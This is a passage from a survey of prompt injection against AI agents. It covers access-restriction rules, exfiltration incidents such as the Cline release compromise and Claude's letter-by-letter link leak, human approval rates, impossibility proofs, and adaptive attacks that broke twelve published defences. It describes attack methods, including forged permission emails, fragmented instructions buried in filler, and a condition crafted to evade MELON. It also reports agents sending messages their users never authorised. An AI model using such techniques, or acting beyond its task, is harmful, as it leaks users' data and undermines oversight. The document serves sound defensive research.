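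Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, is more pessimistic, and wrote in August 2025 that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, explain that keeping agents away from untrusted text is unattractive because the web access that exposes them to attack also makes them useful. Evron, in *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, summarises their position as a trilemma in which an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes their view that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science".

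*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats injection as the first of seven steps in an attack. The attacker may then gain further privileges, explore the system, secure lasting access, take remote control and spread to other systems before reaching the final goal. A defender who fails to stop the injection can still interrupt a later step.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument, although it relies heavily on training. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) observes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit. In 2025, outside researchers reported one attack that worked in 50% of tests. It used an email that looked like an ordinary follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant was authorised to submit an employee's details to an outside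 system. Filters usually miss such messages because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer provides training but also caps the refunds, because some customers will lie successfully. ChatGPT's equivalent of the cap is a check called Safe Url, meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The software then either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This is a milder remedy than Willison's or Meta's, because ChatGPT keeps all three abilities of the trifecta.

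### What three agents would have to give up

Meta works through how its rule applies to an email assistant, and gives one or two configurations each for browsing agents and coding agents. The table applies the same reasoning to every combination.

| Agent | Giving up untrusted content | Giving up private data and sensitive systems | Giving up unsupervised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Reads only mail from trusted senders | Works in a test mailbox | Writes only to trusted recipients, or waits for approval of each draft |
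| Coding agent | Reads only material by approved authors | Works on a copy of the project without passwords or live systems | Has no network connection, and a person reviews its changes |
| Browser agent | Visits only approved sites | Runs without the user's logins | Asks before each booking or payment, and opens only addresses from trusted sources |

For an email assistant, the first option excludes every message from a new customer, and the middle option defeats the assistant's purpose. That leaves restrictions on sending. In the meeting notes example, an assistant that can write only to the user's existing contacts cannot send anything to either of the attacker's addresses, even if it does not recognise the attack. The same restriction would also block the user's first email to a genuine new colleague.

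The coding agent in Meta's example works on a company's live systems with little supervision, so Meta keeps out untrusted content by filtering everything the agent reads by author. The agent could not read a stranger's bug report or most public documentation unless a person had cleared it first. A browser agent is the hardest to fit into one configuration. It can research the open web well without logins, but to book a flight it needs the user's account and payment card, and the user then has to confirm each step.

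An agent can change its combination of access during a session if the changes happen in the right order. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet first, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. An injection from the web would still be in the context window, but it could not make the agent send the files anywhere. It could still make the agent damage the files if the agent were able to edit them, so the rule, read strictly, would require removing that ability too.

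### Closing the way out

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is by far the easiest to restrict without making a system much less useful. A sandbox can block a coding agent's outgoing connections, whatever commands the model produces. Johann Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, monitoring them, and keeping home directories and cloud passwords out of their reach. Logged-out browsing instead removes access to private data. Websites treat the agent as an anonymous visitor, so an injection cannot use it to read the user's account.

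In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT users. It limits outgoing network requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker, but injections can still distort an answer. Willison welcomed it because its restrictions are deterministic and no language model decides whether to apply them. He also pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings give weaker protection against data theft. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the mode was meant for people at elevated risk and made ChatGPT somewhat less useful.

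Restricting an agent to a list of permitted destinations doesn't prevent leaks if an attacker can retrieve data through any one of them. The email program Superhuman allowed images from a Google address, and researchers showed that an injected instruction could make the assistant add data to a request to that address, where a form would record it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, so an attacker could have it upload the victim's files there under the attacker's account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork needed approval to email anyone except the user, but an image in an email to the user could leak data when the user opened the message.

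A flaw in the ordinary Claude chatbot shows how little an attacker needs. Claude could remember facts from past conversations and had a tool for opening web pages. Anthropic knew that an attacker might ask Claude to add those facts to a web address, so the tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened.

Ayush Paul, who reported the flaw in July 2026, exploited the permission to follow links. His site showed Claude a fake security check with instructions to find the user's profile by following links, one letter at a time. Claude never composed an address, but each link it chose revealed one more letter to the site's server, which then offered new links for the next letter. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves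 as Claude, which made it harder for anyone else to notice. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. The fix makes the tool somewhat less useful, since following links is much of what a person does when researching a subject.

### Whether people read approval requests

Every version of this view relies on human approval for actions too useful to forbid. The joint guidance calls for human approval before costly or irreversible steps, including resetting systems, deleting critical records and making outgoing network connections. It adds that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

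The protection depends on the person reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

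The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to the classifier would thus have caught only six more commands.

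Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers are with their own projects. On the other hand, the dangerous commands were conspicuous, and a request to email the budget to an address with one letter changed would probably fool more people. Users seem to pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A designer might do better to ask users for one decision about a whole plan than for fifty about single commands, although an approved plan may not specify the values that an attacker can alter.

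Replacing the person who approves actions with a classifier brings back the uncertainty that access rules were meant to remove. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got through. Rehberger later reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. The agent unpacked an archive and ran harmless-looking code, which loaded a hostile file from the archive in place of a standard one. In a few runs Claude detected the intrusion and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. As one of Willison's readers pointed out, the attack involved no injected instruction. A sandbox would still have limited the damage.

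### Demonstrations and victims

Most of the published record consists of demonstrations in which researchers attack their own accounts and tell the vendor. There were many in July 2026. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports that researchers tested seven AI browsers and could trick the agents in four of them into handing over personal data. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts four more attacks on agents by four teams within about ten days. One involved poisoned memory. In another, Manifold Security found that any other extension in the browser could hijack Claude for Chrome by forging a mouse click, which made Claude carry out a built-in task such as reading the user's email. The agent's access determined how much the attacker could get, even though this was not prompt injection, since no text deceived the model.

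Documented attacks on real victims are much rarer. The clearest case involves Cline, a coding agent whose developers used Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the researcher Adnan Khan showed that a report's title could make Claude install and run a malicious program. Claude's lack of access to the keys for publishing new versions of Cline should have contained the damage. But the sorting job shared a cache of downloaded files with the nightly release job. The malicious program could replace files in the cache, and the release job would later load them and expose the publishing keys.

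Khan reported this privately, and Cline was slow to respond. An anonymous attacker then published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who downloaded it. The attacker did nothing worse, though control of a release could have allowed much more harm.

In a second case, hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to attach a new email address to them. Willison thinks this hardly counts as prompt injection, because the hackers simply asked for something the chatbot had the power to do. The chatbot took messages from anyone, could reach private accounts and could change them. Under Meta's own Rule of Two, a chatbot with all three of these properties should not have acted without supervision.

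The attacker may also be an agent. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent with internet access mistook a public software project for part of its exercise. It posted a bug report there containing an injection aimed at other coding agents. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

These cases cannot show how common attacks are. Researchers publish their successes, and victims may never find out that their data was sent out in an image address. OpenAI writes that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT try to send private information from a conversation to a third party, and that most fail because the model refuses, but it gives no counts. Willison wrote in December 2025 that there had been no headline-grabbing case of real economic harm, and in May 2026 that the major disaster he expected had still not happened. Attackers may have easier methods, or the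 vendors' defences may be working. Rehberger argues that organisations that trust unreliable output without suffering a successful attack come to mistake the absence of one for security.

### When separate sessions turn out to be connected

The Cline attack is a difficult case for the Rule of Two. The agent that read the bug reports had no access to the publishing keys, so it appeared to lack property [B], but a shared cache gave it that property indirectly. Counting an agent's abilities is not enough if something it writes can later reach a more privileged process.

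An agent's long-term memory creates the same kind of connection by design. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent reads hidden text on a web page and stores it as a fact. Weeks later, the agent retrieves it and relies on it in an unrelated task. A session that looks free of untrusted content may therefore contain some from an earlier session. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Schneier and Raghavan point out that clearing the memory also deletes everything useful in it, while a summary of the conversation may preserve the injection.

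Ordinary documents can also spread an attack. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy showed that instructions hidden in a source document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into the document it was helping to write, which could then infect the next one. Microsoft had 144 days' notice, but no measure it had taken covered the whole class of attack.

A developer could close this gap by treating everything that an exposed session writes as untrusted in later sessions. The software would then have to record where each memory and document came from, and this kind of labelling made FIDES more complicated than a simple access rule. Without such records, nearly all of a heavily used assistant's memory would soon count as untrusted.

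### Users who want all three

The stronger objection is that people often want the forbidden combination. An assistant that reads incoming mail, knows the user's affairs and replies has all three properties. OpenAI's advice to give agents narrow tasks discourages this use. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* quotes the company's example of a request to avoid, which is to review the user's email and take whatever action is needed. Meta concedes that some uses people want will not fit its rule, including background tasks in which stopping for approval is disruptive.

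Users also remove restrictions themselves, so a rule that would be safe if followed may protect few people in practice. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

If trained models and classifiers become reliable enough, the rule might no longer be necessary, and Meta's wording allows for this. Anthropic's staff think they are close to that level of reliability. After all 720 attempts by outside testers against Claude models in auto mode failed, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package whose instructions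 tell the agent to use a second package to download necessary files before running the tests. The second package steals data. A programmer might reasonably follow the same instructions, and Willison could not see how any version of auto mode would recognise the theft. He decided to put more effort into running agents where they have no access to anything that could cause harm.

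## Whether instructions and data can be told apart at all

Legitimate software packages come with instructions much like those in the data-stealing package Willison described. An agent that never followed such instructions would avoid the theft but would struggle to install any software.

All four views assume that someone can say what an agent should accept from outside text. A company that trains a model must choose the right answer for every training example. A developer who labels tokens as data must decide what the model may do with data, and software that enforces rules needs a policy on which outside values may reach which tools. Restricting access requires the least judgment, because the developer only has to ask who could have written a text, but most useful agents read something that a stranger could have written. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection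 in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The same sentence can be a helpful step in one document and an attack in another.

### Instructions that an agent needs

Agents gain many of their abilities from instructions that third parties wrote. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives as examples tool descriptions, programming documentation, links to further pages, and "skills", which are files that teach an agent a new procedure. Web browsers also load code from other sites, but they record the address of each script and can confine what it does. Agents usually have no reliable record of who wrote an instruction and no equally dependable way to limit its authority.

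*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well defences cope with helpful instructions. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily life, and each requires the agent to follow at least one third-party instruction, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. By the paper's count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan because of something it finds. The table shows the paper's findings for GPT-4o with three classifiers that screen tool results.

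| Screening | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |

ProtectAI and PIGuard stopped nearly every attack, but they could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones, so the agent completed almost none of its tasks. PromptGuard 2 let the helpful instructions through, along with many of the attacks. When it detected an attack, it discarded the whole tool result, including information the task needed.

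Meta-SecAlign, the Llama model that Chen and colleagues trained to ignore injected instructions, did better, completing 55.0% of the tasks while 9.0% of attacks succeeded. Every task depends on an outside instruction, so the model evidently did not learn to ignore all such instructions, even though its training examples never rewarded it for following one. Li and colleagues used a standard attack that they acknowledge is weak against the latest models, so their results are better evidence of lost usefulness than of security.

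They also object to the placement of some of AgentDojo's injections. In one case the hostile instruction is in the main text of a website belonging to a harmless character called Dora, so a defence cannot determine whether she wrote it. AgentDyn puts its version in an advertising banner, which a stranger could plausibly buy. An agent can use this clue only if it can see which part of the page the text came from.

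### Commands that a translator must keep

Other tasks require a model to work on a command without obeying it. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) imagine a product review containing an instruction to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. A translator should translate that sentence like any other. A summariser may mention it or leave it out, but should not obey it.

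Most benchmarks record only whether the model obeyed an inserted instruction, so in a translation task, a model that deletes the instruction scores as well as one that translates it. Hermon and colleagues built test cases in which ignoring the inserted text and treating it as data produce different outputs. In one, the model has to list the universities in a document, and the researchers insert a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it lists only the other universities.

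The study tested 48 combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings on 1,168 translation, editing, listing and counting tasks, each with an inserted question. Security is the share of cases in which the model did not obey the inserted question, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore the question.

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
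| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

No combination did well on both measures. Giving models the most time to reason raised security by 12.6 percentage points on average but left fidelity about the same. The pattern also appeared in 252 tests with tools. GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but its fidelity was 67.1%. The SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B had 98.0% security but only 31.7% fidelity.

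The fidelity score is lenient because it counts refusals and garbled answers as successes, as long as the model did not skip the inserted text. With ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data, a small Llama model ignored the inserted question in 24.7% of cases and processed it correctly in 39.6%. The other 35.7% matched neither expected answer but still count towards its fidelity score of 75.3%.

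Much of the loss seems to come from how developers train the defences. SecAlign's training examples reward a model for not answering an injected question, but never for translating or editing one. Hermon and colleagues trained the small SecAlign model further, ranking answers that processed the question above answers that ignored it, and answers that obeyed it last. When they tested the model on editing, which they had left out of this training, the share of questions it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and the share it obeyed fell from 1.1% to 0.7%. The injected questions were harmless and fixed in advance, so the experiment does not show that the improved model would withstand a determined attacker.

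When a passage remains ambiguous, the right choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Hermon and colleagues show that a system choosing between keeping and deleting a passage should delete it when

α > *C*<sub>fid</sub> / (*C*<sub>fid</sub> + *C*<sub>sec</sub>)

- α is the probability that the passage is hostile.
- *C*<sub>fid</sub> is the cost of deleting a harmless passage.
- *C*<sub>sec</sub> is the cost of keeping a hostile one.

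If hijacking a payment agent would do 99 times as much harm as deleting a harmless passage, the system should delete anything with more than a 1% chance of being hostile. If deleting a harmless passage would do four times as much harm to a translation service as a hijack, the service should delete only passages with more than an 80% chance of being hostile. A passage with a 10% chance should therefore stay in the translation but never reach the payment agent, so a filter that applies the same threshold to both systems will be wrong for one of them.

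### Two rules for the same notes

Researchers define the boundary in at least two ways. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) states the strict rule that a system should never follow instructions in data. A looser rule allows an agent to follow an instruction in outside text if the user's task authorises it.

In the meeting notes example, suppose a colleague adds a line asking whoever sends the budget to use the corrected version in the finance folder.

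| Text in the notes | Strict rule | Authorisation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's line about the corrected budget | Ignores it and sends the old version | Follows it, since choosing the right file is part of the task |
| Attacker's request for the salary file | Ignores it | Ignores it, if the agent judges the limits of the task correctly |
| Attacker's swapped address | Uses it, because an address is not an instruction | Uses it, because the user asked for the address in the notes |

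The strict rule blocks useful work and still lets the swapped address through. The authorisation rule allows the work, but it also lets an attacker who can edit the notes write the line about a corrected budget and point it at a file with false figures.

The authorisation rule is weakest when the user hands over the decision entirely. In an example from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a user asks an agent to open an email saying that their account is frozen and follow the steps in it. The email is a fraud, and the steps lead to a website that collects the secret phrase protecting the user's cryptocurrency. The user did authorise those steps. In some tests of this kind, the planning model replaced a harmful step with a protective one, which requires an understanding of fraud that neither rule describes.

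Agents also misjudge the limits of a task when nobody is attacking them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave agents an email thread with two requests. The user had authorised an internal job, such as updating a tracker, but not a message to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. However, people seldom spell out what an assistant may not do.

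Training a model to resist injections does not necessarily teach it these limits. In another test, the user asked only for a summary of some emails, so the agent should have sent nothing. An undefended Llama model replied to 49.8% of ordinary emails and 54.0% of emails that falsely claimed the assistant had permission to reply. The version trained with SecAlign replied to 85.1% and 88.2%, respectively. The false claim made little difference to either model, so the main fault was a poor grasp of the user's request. The developer had also told the agent to send appropriate replies without checking first, which probably raised all four rates.

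Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose replacing the boundary between instructions and data with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and under what authority it moves. A prompt injection is then an attempt to make the agent believe something false about one of these. This definition covers the swapped address, because the agent is wrong about who will receive the budget. But it gives the agent no way to discover the mistake, so it is more useful for describing attacks than for stopping them.

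### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that ordinary language models can never prevent prompt injection perfectly. The property they require is called Semantic-Faithful Control. When two pieces of untrusted text mean the same thing, the model must make the same control decisions with the same probabilities:

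if *u* ≡ *u*′, then *C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u*′)

- *s* is the trusted instructions.
- *u* and *u*′ are two versions of the untrusted text, and ≡ means that they have the same meaning for the task. One might be plain English and the other the same sentence in lookalike letters.
- *C* gives the probability of each control decision, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory.

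The property is that a model's response may depend on what a document means but not on how someone has encoded that meaning. Automated searches such as GCG have found apparently nonsensical strings that break this property by turning a model's refusal into compliance.

The proof has three steps.

1. **The model cannot always tell where text came from.** A word has the same embedding in a trusted instruction as in a stranger's email. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible guess about the source has an error rate of ½ × (1 − TV). Here TV is the total variation distance between the model's representations of trusted and untrusted text. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.
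2. **Untrusted text affects the decision.** Attention gives some weight to the document when the model computes its output, because otherwise the model could not use the document.
3. **Training covers only some encodings.** There are endless ways to encode the same request, and training includes a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

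If the total variation distance is 0.98, the minimum error is ½ × 0.02, or 1%. To see why, suppose that 98% of trusted text has representations that untrusted text never has, and that the reverse holds for 98% of untrusted text. The remaining 2% of trusted text looks exactly like the remaining 2% of untrusted text. The model can only guess there, so it gets half of that 2% wrong.

Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside this shared processing can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control, so perfect prevention is impossible there. They exempt models that use separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models whose attention strictly blocks untrusted text from influencing control decisions, and systems in which outside software authorises actions.

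### Where the proof falls short

Step 1 is true of raw embeddings, which carry no information except the word itself. But a model computes its output from contextual representations, which are vectors it has revised using the surrounding tokens. Pant and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in these representations. In a small Llama model, they measured a statistical distance between system prompts and user messages that started at 0.61, peaked at 0.91 in an early layer and ended at 0.76. This statistic is maximum mean discrepancy, not the total variation distance in their formula, and it can be small even when two distributions do not overlap at all. The system prompts and user messages also differed in content, so the measurement mixes the effects of subject matter and source.

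The assumption may also be false for some systems. Pant and colleagues dismiss role markers because an attacker can forge them, but StruQ's software deletes forged markers from the data before the model receives it. The real markers then reliably show where the data begins, and the proof doesn't rule out a model that uses them to keep its representations of instructions and data fully separate. The experiments on role confusion suggest that current models don't do this, but they don't establish a mathematical limit.

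Step 3 has a gap in its logic. Pant and colleagues show that training on some encodings cannot guarantee the right behaviour on a new one, and then conclude that the behaviour on the new one is wrong. But a model may still behave correctly without that guarantee. The step also has little to do with shared embeddings, since any system that learns from a finite set of examples has the same uncertainty.

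Pant and colleagues call Semantic-Faithful Control a minimal requirement for secure agents, but the property is a poor match for prompt injection. If correcting a spelling mistake raises a model's chance of refusing a request from 99.90% to 99.91%, the model has violated the property, even though no attack has succeeded. Meanwhile, a model that obeys every injected command, however the attacker encodes it, satisfies the property perfectly.

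Even a flawless version of the proof would not establish how often attacks succeed. A 1% error in identifying the source could lead to a lower attack success rate if the model refuses the misidentified command for some other reason, or a higher one if an attacker learns to produce exactly the text that the model misidentifies. The theorem is consistent with attacks succeeding once in ten attempts or once in a trillion. When Pant and colleagues tried five known attacks on two small models, both models refused every time. The researchers accept that imperfect defences are worth having and claim only to rule out a complete one.

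The exemptions to Pant and colleagues' impossibility theorem matter more in practice than the impossibility itself. The theorem does not cover a reference monitor that authorises each action, so a developer who wants a guarantee could look for one there. But an exempt design is not necessarily secure. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an early example of the separation they want, yet it gave only modest protection against one set of attacks.

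### Other impossibility results

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a simpler result that applies to every architecture. Suppose someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have made it up. If everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. Its chance of paying the attacker is *p*, and its chance of refusing the genuine claim is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more.

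The same reasoning applies to the meeting notes if the agent has no other source for the colleague's address. The proof does not show that such identical situations arise in every system. It also suggests a remedy, since checking the approval or the address against a trusted record makes the two situations different. This proof is the most useful of the formal results for a developer because it shows what information the agent lacks.

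*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. A wrapper cannot make every prompt safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts stay similar after rewriting. Prompts on the border of safety have safe prompts close by, which the wrapper leaves unchanged, so it must leave at least one borderline prompt unchanged too. The proof also requires a connected space of prompts, in which one can move gradually from any prompt to any other. Many real defences don't meet these conditions. For example, a filter that passes one email and blocks a nearly identical one is not continuous.

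Computability theory sets another kind of limit, on a program's ability to classify every possible output correctly as breaking a policy or not. *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) includes a result about infinitely many errors, but notes that this sets no minimum average error and does not determine how likely or damaging a successful attack would be. For example, a guard could be wrong about infinitely many outputs that almost never occur.

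### Attacks with nothing to recognise

Many defences look for instructions in the data, so an attacker can try to do without them, as with the swapped address, or by telling the agent something false. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) considers the danger of false statements when investigators use language models to examine seized files, where a suspect may have planted misleading text. One detector, DataSentinel, gives a model a test instruction and raises an alarm if the document stops the model from following it. A false statement doesn't interfere with the test instruction, so it raises no alarm. Such attacks don't always work. The same paper cites an experiment in which comments claiming that some code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

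False claims about permission can be much more effective. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write emails to an assistant whose user had not authorised any replies. They barred the attacker from giving the assistant commands, so the attacker could only suggest that permission already existed. The most common successful method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. With up to 45 attempts per case, the attacker got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an email in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the emails it started from. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. The assistant had no way to check whether the user had written the quoted message, although a real email system could look for it in the user's sent mail.

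Two classifiers designed to catch injections did about as well as chance at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed permission from otherwise identical emails that made no such claim. This is partly because the researchers removed the vocabulary that such classifiers look for and did not show the classifiers the user's request, which is what makes the claim false.

An attacker can also break up an instruction so that no single passage contains it. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each malicious request into two fragments and buried them in thousands of tokens of filler. Another passage, the reconstruction cue, instructed the agent to find and combine the fragments and act on the result, without mentioning the goal. A second language model then revised the fragments and the cue based on what the agent did, for up to 129 trial runs.

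An attack that splits an instruction into fragments and adds filler succeeded in 61.4% of cases across seven models with access to email, GitHub or Slack. A similar search that kept the whole instruction in one place succeeded in 32.8%. Tests on four of the models show that the attack needs both the fragments and the filler.

| Average attack success, four models | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
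|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0% | 75.3% |

The attack also worked in 40.7% of cases when the fragments arrived in separate tool results, so a filter that examines each result by itself may never receive the whole request. When Lee and colleagues removed the fragments and left only the cue, the attack never succeeded. But the cue is still an instruction in untrusted text, so an agent that followed the strict rule would ignore it and leave the fragments separate. The experiment therefore exposes a weakness in detecting hostile requests, but does not show that separation is impossible.

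The results also differ greatly between models. The fragmented attack succeeded in 91.4% of cases on Gemma 4 31B, but in 8.6% (7 of 81) on GPT-5.6 Luna, from the generation that OpenAI trained against GPT-Red's attacks. When the instruction was in one piece, only 1 of the 81 attacks on Luna succeeded.

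## Whether trained resistance holds against attackers who adapt

GPT-5.6 Luna resisted most of the fragmented attacks, but the best attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained succeeded against it 36% of the time. In an Anthropic test that used human-written attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 43.9% chance of success. Attack success rates depend on the attacker as well as the model, so a developer who trains a model to resist known attacks still has to test it against attackers who study the trained model and revise their attacks.

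### Twelve defences before and after

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran this kind of test on twelve published defences. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and allowed themselves large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether they could break each defence, not how cheaply. All their attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposed some hostile texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop with four kinds of attacker:

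- a gradient search, like the GCG attack that Chen and colleagues used to test StruQ;
- a language model that reinforcement learning made steadily better at writing attacks;
- a search in which a language model kept altering the most successful attacks so far;
- people, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition.

Most of the twelve defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching held AgentDojo's fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%, and Meta-SecAlign's reported rate on the same benchmark was about 2%. The table shows the results against automated attackers that adapted. RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaking.

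| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text according to its source | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains on preferred and rejected answers | 96% |
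| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful outputs | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers that screen text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier that screens text | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | above 80% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the design |

Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. A common technique was to present the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task. Prompt sandwiching does not help against this, because reminding the agent of the user's request also gives it a reason to complete the supposed first step. Other texts resembled ordinary office notes about company policy, so a classifier that flagged them would also flag many genuine notes. Against StruQ, the attacker usually imitated the developer's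 instructions.

An attacker can exploit a defence's own procedure, as one did with MELON. MELON runs the agent once as normal, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, to summarise the tool results. If the agent requests the same action both times, something in the tool results must have caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who had read about this design added a condition telling the model to ignore the injected instruction when it was only summarising, so the malicious action appeared in the first run but not in the second.

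People also broke every defence they attacked. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and human participants succeeded in all of them, though the human figure combines the attempts of many people.

Nasr and colleagues used whichever benchmark suited each defence, so readers cannot use the table to rank the defences. The attacker facing the classifiers received their confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email would not normally have. The training-based defences had learned from attacks prepared in advance. Research on image classifiers found that such training fails against adaptive attacks, and that training gives meaningful protection only when the attacker keeps searching for new weaknesses while the model learns. OpenAI's self-play with GPT-Red includes this continued search, so the failure of StruQ and Meta-SecAlign does not show that self-play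 will fail too.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025), by Pandya and colleagues, breaks StruQ and SecAlign with different, "architecture-aware" attacks, which use knowledge of how the model processes text internally to guide a gradient search and so need the model's weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that a simpler method was more effective against agents. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a gradient search succeeded in 24.1% of cases, while a language model that revised its attacks after reading the agent's replies succeeded in 45.2%. The second method needs only ordinary access to the agent. Run directly against GPT-5, it succeeded about 5% of the time, but injections tuned on the small open models did not work on GPT-5, so attackers gain a good deal from developing their attacks on the real target.

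### Attacks from a public competition

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in 2026. Contestants attacked leading models through an interactive page and kept finding injections that worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* cites the competition as evidence that the weakness persists across model families and that attacks often fail to transfer between open models and leading commercial ones.

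Gray Swan then built a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. Contestants searched for attacks in 28 new scenarios involving coding, operating a computer through its screen, and using tools. The attacks had to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives results for 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked well across several models.

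| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
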